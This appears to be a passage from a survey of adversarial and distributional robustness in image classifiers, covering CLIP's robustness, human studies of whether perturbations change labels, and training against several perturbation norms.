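Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that adversarial scores are a poor guide to chance errors even for a single prediction. They replace the distance to the nearest adversarial example with a form of probabilistic robustness in which each input can have its own error distribution.

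The two measures can rank predictions in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier predicts fog from readings of temperature and humidity. One forecast changes if the temperature reading is 1 unit too high, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Another changes if the humidity reading is 2 units too high, and that sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The second forecast is twice as far from its nearest adversarial example, but chance errors will change it about 16% of the time, compared with about 3 times in 10 million for the first.

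Measuring each direction in units of its typical error could fix the distance measure, but this requires the same knowledge of the errors as Scher and Trügler's method. Their method relies on random sampling and suits only inputs with few dimensions, so it cannot yet replace adversarial scores on photographs.

### Regularities and their causes

A comparison of hundreds of existing networks can establish a pattern, such as the close relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2. It can also refute a general claim, for instance that robustness to corruptions guarantees robustness to natural shifts. But it can't show why one network is more robust than another, because networks from different teams differ in architecture, data and training at once.

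Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under changed brightness or Gaussian blur was among the better predictors of accuracy on new photographs. Yet networks trained with altered brightness or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

To learn about causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Taori and colleagues varied the amount of data by training networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer classes. Ordinary accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind therefore seem to move a network along the line but not above it, at least up to the size of ImageNet. For this reason, *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) uses effective robustness to compare sources of training data.

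### Models trained on web-scale data

CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, did far better on many shifted test sets than networks trained on ImageNet. It learned from hundreds of millions of web images, and researchers have disagreed about whether its advantage comes from the captions, the variety of the images or training data that already included the test conditions.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately. The number of images, the captions and CLIP's loss function explained little or none of it, but replacing ImageNet photographs with those from another large collection changed robustness substantially. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) extended this work and found that architecture, network size, image resolution and the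 choice of classes could also have large effects.

A later comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), seems to favour the captions. Of the 15 networks with the highest accuracy on shifted images, 14 had trained on images with text. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best network trained on a large collection without labels or text. The paper suggests that language contributes to the difference. However, it compares existing networks whose training images also differed, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the captions.

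The debate about overlap between training and test images depended on whether overlap meant near-copies or a shared style. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and accuracy hardly fell. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the earlier paper, showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 10 million, were still drawings, paintings or other renditions. The network could therefore still learn the style of the test images without seeing near-copies of them.

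Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
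| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The architecture, training method and number of images were the same in all three cases, so the training images must have caused the difference. The effect was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On unfamiliar photographs, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the network trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as those trained on random web images. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's success with renditions but not its advantage on photographs. That advantage could still come from another kind of overlap, since web photographs show objects from many angles and against many backgrounds.

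Training on varied images can help a network handle styles it has never seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used controlled training sets and found that CLIP needed several styles in training before it could generalise to a new one. In web data, the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of overlap with the test data, because a more varied collection is also more likely to contain the test condition.

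### New distortions for current models

ImageNet-C has the same problem. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that web images with similar noise, blur and compression are easy to find, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a network can handle something new. Li, Klein and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 networks on 16 broad classes.

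A large web-trained network classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. After further training on the same distortions, its accuracy rose to 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the images with stickers. Most of the distorted images therefore still contained enough information to classify them correctly, but the network had failed to use it before the further training.

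Even so, the best network for each distortion roughly matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of real progress on unfamiliar images. It is good evidence that exposure to the test condition does not explain everything, but it does not show what produced the progress. The two general-purpose models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also had difficulty with the distortions, although newer models have replaced both.

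Other recent work finds that robustness still varies with the type of change. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) generated corruptions suited to six real-world uses and found large differences in robustness. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that methods for adapting a model to a new type of image during use can make it perform worse on corrupted images.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) argues that models that answer questions about images can still be fragile, and cites *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests current model families under many distortions, as part of the evidence. It points out that corruption tests mainly measure whether a model can perceive the image. A model may see every object correctly and still reason badly because of a misleading but clearly visible detail, so the paper adds such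 meaningful distractions to the usual corruptions.

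## Studies of how people see perturbed inputs

Researchers usually keep perturbation budgets small so that the perturbation does not change what the image shows. If it does, robust risk penalises the right answer and rewards the wrong one, because it still uses the original label. Researchers can test whether a budget is small enough by showing people perturbed images and asking what they see.

### Excessive invariance

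Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network's sensitivity to changes that people ignore, but a network can also ignore changes that people would react to, a failure known as excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) with an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its final output. For ImageNet, that output consists of 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that are not used for classification. They combined the class scores of one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first.

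A gradient-based version of the attack had nearly the same effect on an ordinary 152-layer ResNet. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right class but not for using all the evidence. But they didn't limit the size of the changes, so their results don't show that the problem arises within a perturbation budget.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), added such a limit. One of its examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel value above 0.5 white and every other value black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so an L_∞ perturbation of 0.4 rarely has any effect, and the classifier is very robust. But a perturbation of that size can also add the missing strokes of a 4 to a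 1 in dark grey. A person then sees a 4, while the rest of the classifier still receives the original 1.

### Why too large a budget forces this error

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no perturbation budget solves the problem. Suppose that the smallest perturbation that changes the object in a photograph has size 2, and that shifting the whole picture slightly to one side, which leaves the object the same, has size 3. A network robust only to perturbations smaller than 2 may misclassify the shifted picture. A network robust to perturbations up to size 3 classifies it correctly, but must also keep its old answer, which is now wrong, when a perturbation of size 2 changes the object.

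A single budget could separate harmless changes from changes of class only if every harmless change were smaller than every change of class. Norms do not have this property. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of L_2 length 19, whereas random noise of the same length was imperceptible. They also prove that finding a distance with this property is as hard as the classification task, because such a distance would make it possible to classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Perceptual distances, which are designed to imitate human judgements of similarity, can therefore only approximate such a distance.

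A network trained with too large a budget can still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a model, simplified here. One input value is +0.5 or −0.5 and defines the true class. A second value is +1 or −1 and doesn't define the class, but it matches the class in nearly all the collected data because the data set leaves out unusual cases. An attacker with an L_∞ budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first value but not the second. The most robust classifier therefore uses only the second value. Its robust accuracy is almost perfect, but its output stays the same when the first value, and with it the true class, changes.

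In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and remains useful under L_∞ perturbations of size 0.4, although people would not define an 8 that way.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

To find out how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues generated perturbations without using any network. For each of 100 MNIST test images, they took images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and chose the one closest to the test image. They then changed the test image to look more like the chosen one. One version limited the L_0 norm, which is the number of changed pixels, and its successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other versions let each pixel change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 of the full range. One researcher also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

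Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Perturbation | Method | Images with a new agreed label |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | automatic | 55% |
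| L_∞, budget 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| L_∞, budget 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| L_∞, budget 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| L_∞, budget 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

The automatic attack missed many possible changes of class at a budget of 0.4. People saw a different digit in most of the hand-altered images, which refutes the assumption that this budget preserves the label.

Zhang and colleagues had published a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels on 12%, about the level of guessing. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but the network should have changed its answer on these images.

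Training for robustness made this failure more common. On the images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with that budget never did. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 21 images, and each altered image received about five or six human judgements on average. But when the team trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell consistently as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

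Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement with people, because they make it harder for a network to rely on accidental patterns in the data. At large perturbation budgets, though, networks trained this way still did worse than an ordinary network.

The MNIST budget of 0.3 is about 77 pixel levels, almost ten times the 8 levels usually allowed for CIFAR-10, so the results on digits don't show that the usual budget for photographs is too large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. They cite earlier work in which changes of 25 levels reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

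### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the usual budget of 8 levels as part of a larger study of why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains so far below 100%. They first asked whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss on perturbed test images. The main one is

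loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E remains. The values of B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. For images as good as real ones, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

Another fit converts this loss into accuracy:

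accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

With unlimited parameters and perfect data, the loss would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at about 90%.

The formulas also led to more efficient training. A network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about 1 point more than an earlier network that had 267 million parameters and took the same amount of computation to train. The team trained its best network, which has 366 million parameters, on 500 million images, some of them repeated. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unperturbed images. For a network of this size and images of this quality, the formulas predict a robust accuracy of about 74%. They imply that doubling the size of both the network and the data set, which takes about four times as much computation, would add only about 1.5 points.

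Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation they used for their best network. They assume that training methods and architectures stay the same, so the estimate is a reason to look for better methods and doesn't prove that human performance is out of reach.

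The ceiling of 90% is less certain than the measured scores because it is far above the accuracy of any network in the study. A second formula, which fits data sets of very low quality better, gives E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a ceiling of about 87%.

### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 test

To find out what might cause such a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified every perturbed image, rated their confidence as low or high, and later did the same for the unperturbed versions. GPT-4 also classified the perturbed images.

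The three people were right about 64% of the perturbed images on average. Assuming they would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of the adversarial images no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate.

A stricter count gives a lower figure of 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, a perturbed horse could look like a dog. The other invalid images did not clearly show the labelled object.

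The perturbations caused only part of the human error. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the unperturbed versions, so they must have misjudged more than a tenth of the unperturbed ones too. Roughly a third of the 10% error may therefore have come from images that were already hard to recognise, which is not surprising at 32 by 32 pixels.

The study used many images but only three raters, all from the team testing the idea. Their familiarity with CIFAR-10 probably helped them, but they also knew the purpose of the study. The team has put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others can add to the estimates. Repeating the study with independent raters would be especially useful, with the same images shown in random order, some perturbed and some not.

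Such a study should also include the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack. Nobody in the original study checked whether people still saw the labelled object in them. If some of these images had changed class, the network's "correct" answers on them would be cases of excessive invariance, like those on handwritten digits. Because the original study checked only images that the network had misclassified, removing the 727 invalid ones could only raise robust accuracy, which went from 73.71% to 79.49%.

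The predicted ceiling and the estimated human accuracy are both about 90%, which is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence, because the human figure depends on perturbations designed to fool one particular network. Perturbations designed for a more robust network might look more like real changes of class and mislead people more often. Still, the study is good evidence that an L_∞ budget of 8 levels changes what people see in some CIFAR-10 images. If so, a perfect score on RobustBench, which uses this budget and the original labels, would require a network to classify some perturbed images differently from people.

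### Perturbations that influence people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations designed for networks also influence people when the object stays recognisable. They used ten networks, each with an added layer that blurs the outer parts of the image as the human eye does. They perturbed ImageNet photographs so that all ten networks would confuse two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice.

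Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short further processing of the image. They then chose between the two classes. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but destroyed its relation to the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks less than 1.5% of the time.

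People made more mistakes with the adversarial perturbations than with the flipped ones. In another condition, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the class favoured by the perturbation more often than chance, which general damage to the picture can't explain. This effect was clear only when they answered quickly.

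Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. In their main experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, for example, one version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. Participants said which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because the same pair appeared with both questions, a general preference for the sharper or less noisy version could not make participants choose the version perturbed towards the named class more often than chance.

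| Task | Viewing time | Budget, in levels | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, two options | 63–71 milliseconds | 32 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
| Name the object, cat or dog | unlimited | 32 | 13.5% errors, compared with 8.9% for flipped perturbations |
| Choose the more cat-like or truck-like version, and similar pairs | unlimited | 2 | 52% of choices followed the perturbation; chance is 50% |
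| Same | unlimited | 2 to 16, averaged | 55 to 57% of choices followed the perturbation |

The first row comes from Veerabadran and colleagues. Their first experiment has the same number of participants and the same group sizes as the 2018 study, so it is probably a new analysis of the same data rather than an independent replication.

The effects are reliable but small. One would expect a figure of 52% if the perturbation decided 4 trials in 100 and people guessed in the rest. For a network not used to design the perturbations, its choices matched them 85.3% of the time. People made few mistakes, even at 16 levels, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name the object in a single image. A perturbation can therefore influence a comparison without changing the label a person would give, and these results do not show that the budgets were too large.

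Results on other kinds of fooling image depend heavily on the answers people can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate how a network would label many unusual images, including patterns that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputed this, finding that agreement with the networks was weak and varied widely between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement dropped to nearly chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

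### Perturbations designed for robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations can strongly and precisely change the category people see if they are designed with adversarially trained networks, but not if they are designed with ordinary ones. It calls these changes of category "wormholes". According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the effect appears in high-resolution ImageNet photographs under a small L_2 budget, and people may fail to recognise the original object even with extra time. Invalid images therefore do not result only from CIFAR-10's low resolution.

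Salvatore and colleagues write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues found many that do. The robustness of the networks helps to explain this difference. An attack can fool an ordinary network with a faint pattern that means little to a person. A robust network resists such patterns, so a successful attack has to alter edges, textures and shapes that people also use. As networks become more robust, robustness tests are therefore likely to contain more invalid images.

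Invalid images can also enter the training data. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used during training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network was then trained to label as a horse. They suggest removing such images from training, but do not test how much this would help.

### Perturbed text

The number of changed words in a text doesn't reliably show whether its label still applies, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attackers therefore often replace words with supposed synonyms. But if a film review calls a thriller "unpredictable", replacing the word with "erratic" turns praise into criticism, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Other replacements break the grammar, such as changing "she advised me to leave" to "she suggested me to leave".

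A human check of adversarial text should therefore ask separately whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the sentence is still grammatical. Readers can also help find the opposite failure. Tramèr and colleagues point to work by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. A classifier that gives the same answer for both versions is excessively invariant, like the digit classifier that does not respond to the new strokes.

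### Choosing labels for a benchmark

A benchmark needs labels from people who know the classes but did not develop the network or the attack. Almost anyone can label everyday objects, but medical images require specialists. The raters should not know the original label or which images have changed. They also need to be able to answer "none of these" or "unclear". A rater who sees a third object but has only two options must guess, and the guess looks like evidence for one of the two.

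Brief viewing is useful for comparing networks with the early stages of human vision, but an error after a 63-millisecond view doesn't show that the object has changed. To test whether a label is still valid, researchers should give people unlimited time to name the object in a single image. They should also show the same people the unperturbed version at another point in the test, to separate the effect of the perturbation from that of a blurred or badly framed photograph.

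When people disagree about an image, its label can depend on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose two of four raters see a horse and two see a dog in an image labelled "horse". The image is valid under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule, but has no agreed label under the 70% rule used for the handwritten digits. Benchmark designers could report accuracy under both rules, or count such images separately instead of treating either answer as an error. They should also publish the individual judgements, since a network's equal probabilities for "horse" and "dog" may describe the image better than either label.

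The raters have to judge the perturbed images separately for each network, because an attack on a different network may change the same photograph differently. A fixed list of 727 images to exclude would therefore be unreliable for later networks. Judging a random sample of both the errors and the correct answers would take less work than judging every image, and would show how often the benchmark marks an answer wrong when it matches people's judgement and right when it doesn't.

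## Training against one set of perturbations and testing on another

A perturbation set can be too broad, for example if it allows a change of 0.4 per pixel that turns a 1 into a 4. It can also be too narrow and omit changes that an attacker could make without altering the correct label. Adversarial training gives no guarantee against these omitted changes.

### Conflicts between perturbation sets

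Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one set of perturbations can rule out robustness to another. They used the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, in which one strong value usually matches the label and many weak values are each only slightly correlated with it. The L_∞ attacker has a budget just large enough to reverse all the weak values, while the L_1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, has just enough to reverse the strong value.

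After the L_∞ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong value that points to +1 and weak values that point to −1. An input of class −1 looks exactly the same after the L_1 attack. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 also reaches this total.

Rotations and shifts conflict with L_∞ perturbations in nearly the same way. If an attacker can move the strong value to any of N positions, that value is hard to find among the weak ones. The average error under the two attacks is then at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N.

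Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in either set.

| Training | Accuracy, unperturbed | L_∞, 4 levels per value | L_1, 2,000 levels in total | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L_1 attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
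| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The specialised networks reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single network that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%. The best union accuracy achieved was about 5 points lower, so the conflict was much milder than in the theorem.

The network trained only on L_∞ attacks had a union accuracy of 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an L_∞ perturbation and a rotation and shift of the image. Training on the worse of the two raised this to 65.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller L_∞ perturbation. Robustness to each set separately is not enough if an attacker can mix them. Mixing L_1 and L_∞ perturbations helped the attacker less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier,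 mixing wouldn't help the attacker at all, since a mixture's effect on the score is a weighted average of the two full effects and can't exceed the larger one.

On handwritten digits, gradient masking made the problem worse. A network trained with an L_∞ budget of 0.3 kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based L_2 attack but only 14.0% under one that used no gradients. Its first layer discarded pixel values below 0.3, so black background pixels had a gradient of zero, even though an L_2 attack could push a few of them past the threshold. Networks trained on L_∞, L_1 and L_2 attacks together learned the same thresholding, and the best of them had a union accuracy of only 52.4%.

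### Training against several norms

The problem persists in newer networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 points below accuracy under L_∞ attacks alone. L_1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained for L_∞.

Methods for training against several norms differ mainly in how they choose attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, which tries a step in each norm at every iteration of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. E-AT, by Croce and Hein, saves computation by picking either an L_1 or an L_∞ attack at random.

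Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, add a term that keeps the network's answers to different attacks alike:

loss = loss on the worse of the two perturbed images + λ × difference between the two predictions

The two images are usually the L_1 and L_∞ versions of the same photograph. The second term is meant to preserve robustness the network already has, so it applies only when the network classifies the first version correctly. When training from scratch, the method also mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial update.

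They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and budgets of 12 for L_1, 0.5 for L_2 and 8/255 for L_∞. An L_1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 values by the full range, or all 3,072 values by about 1/255 of the range each.

| Method | Accuracy, unperturbed | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over the three attacks | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% |
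| Worst of the three attacks | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 44.6% |

RAMP's lead over training on the worst attack is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The methods differ more clearly when they fine-tune large networks that are already robust to L_∞ attacks. In that setting, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, while E-AT reached 51.6% and 23.4% on the same networks.

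The comparison also depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L_2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5, the union accuracy of E-AT fell to 25.5%, while training on the worst attack gave 35.6%. E-AT never trains on L_2 attacks, which became the most damaging of the three attack types at the larger budget.

Two papers from 2026 report further gains. *S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two other sets of budgets. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, argue that a single set of weights has to compromise between norms. They start with one network robust to L_1 attacks and another robust to L_∞ attacks, and train a curve of intermediate networks that joins them. Networks near each end of the curve are most robust to that end's attacks, and L_2 robustness peaks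 in between. They combine several of these networks as "experts" in one network, where small routers choose which expert's layers process each image.

Zhang and Wang's network had a union accuracy 2.37 percentage points higher than the best rival method on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An attacker can also try to steer an image to the wrong expert, so they leave out experts that are very weak against any one norm. A test of such a network is convincing only if the attack also targets the routers.

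### Perturbations left out of training

Training on more norms doesn't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with eight attacks. Four of the attacks were new, including fog and snow. The snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow adjusted this way fooled networks more often than heavy random snow.

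They score a network's robustness to each attack as

score = 100 × sum of its accuracies at six attack strengths / sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack

A score of 100 on an attack means that the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks other than L_∞ and L_2.

| L_∞ budget in training, in levels | Accuracy, unperturbed | Score, L_∞ attack | Average score, six other attacks |
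|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on L_∞ attacks with a moderate budget improved robustness to all kinds of attack, but raising the budget from 8 to 16 levels improved robustness to L_∞ attacks and reduced it to the others. An evaluation that used only L_∞ attacks would have led to choosing the wrong network. Training on L_2 attacks transferred better to other attacks, with an average robustness score of up to 50.7, but this is only half of what training on each attack achieves.

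Jiang and Singh found that training on several norms helps a little with unfamiliar attacks. They tested CIFAR-10 networks against six attacks, most of them similar to Kang and colleagues'. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all six attacks, was 19.1% after L_∞ training and 26.1% after training with RAMP, which uses several norms. A network designed for random corruptions scored 91.1% on such corruptions and 0.0% against the six attacks.

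### A learned perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many kinds of change at once by limiting how different the perturbed image looks. They measure this with LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network. Both images pass through the same convolutional network, which produces a list of activations at each position in each layer. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x). The distance is then

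d(x, x′) = the Euclidean length of φ(x) − φ(x′)

For example, if the activations at one position are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the second list were (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because it depends only on the proportions within each list.

To check whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The average distance correlated with the share of pairs people called different (r = 0.94) across seven kinds of attack at three strengths.

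Perceptual adversarial training searches for the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance. On 100 ImageNet classes, it gave a union accuracy of 32.5% against five attacks it had not trained on: L_∞, L_2, warping, recolouring and changes to the JPEG coding. L_2 training gave 12.3% and L_∞ training 0.5%. But against L_∞ attacks alone, the L_∞-trained network reached 55.7%, compared with 45.0% for the perceptually trained one.

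On CIFAR-10 the advantage was less clear. Training on the worst of the four attacks in the test gave a union accuracy of 21.4% and an accuracy on unperturbed images of 84.0%. The version with the highest union accuracy reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 71.6%. Another version took a quarter of the time to train that training on the worst attack did and had almost the same union accuracy, 21.9%, with 82.4% accuracy on unperturbed images.

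An attack can also exploit the distance itself, because it comes from a neural network that may hardly respond to changes people notice. For example, each step of one of Laidlaw and colleagues' own attacks goes furthest in the directions that raise the classifier's loss while changing φ least. Suppose one unit of change in direction A changes φ by 1, one unit in direction B changes it by only 0.1, and both raise the loss equally. With a distance limit of 0.5, the best step is about 0.05 units along A and 5 units along B. If people see changes along B as easily as along A, the image looks very different although its LPIPS distance from the original is small.

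The experiment with human viewers included images from Laidlaw and colleagues' two perceptual attacks, and its results suggest that images with a small LPIPS distance that still look different to people were uncommon at the strengths tested. However, those attacks were designed to cause classifier errors. Searching directly for such images would be a harder test.

### Definitions of an admissible perturbation

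These methods imply different answers to the question of which changes should count.

| Definition | Admissible changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm ball | All changes up to one size | Omits small rotations and may include changes of class |
| Perceptual ball | All changes up to one perceptual distance | The distance has errors of its own |
| Transformation model | Everything the model can produce within set limits | Omits whatever the model can't produce |
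| Point-dependent radius | Larger changes where other classes are further away | Requires knowing where the other classes are |
| Label-preserving changes | All changes that leave the true class the same | Requires the true class of every possible input |

A transformation model can follow physical rules, like the program that draws snow, or be a generative network that has learned from examples how images vary. Kang and colleagues avoided generative networks because earlier attacks built on them were weak or unstable. A physical model is easier to interpret, but someone has to establish which changes an attacker or the weather can produce.

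The last definition describes the goal best, but using it for training is circular. To decide whether a perturbed photograph of a dog is admissible, a program must determine whether the photograph still shows a dog. A program that could do this for every image would already be the perfect classifier that training is meant to produce. People can judge a sample of test images, but not the millions of perturbed images that adversarial training generates.

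Allowing every label-preserving change would also make robust accuracy useless for comparing imperfect networks. An attacker could turn any dog photograph into any other, so a single misclassified dog would reduce robust accuracy on all dogs to zero. Removing the requirement to preserve the label doesn't help. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) points out that the task becomes meaningless if an attacker may replace an input with a genuine example of another class.

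### A radius that depends on the point

In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) object to using the same radius for every input. Suppose each input is a single number, and a third of the data lies at each of 0, 1 and 9. The inputs at 0 and 9 belong to class A, and those at 1 belong to class B.

Suppose a dataset has three equally weighted points on a line, with 0 and 9 in class A and 1 in class B. With a perturbation radius of 3, an input of 0.5 could have come from 0 or from 1. No classifier can be right in both cases, so robust accuracy can't exceed two thirds. With a radius of 0.4, a perfect score is possible, but a classifier that switches from B to A at 8.5 can achieve it even though a change of 0.6 makes it misclassify the point at 9. Switching at 5 would protect that point against any change smaller than 4, but the score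 would be the same.

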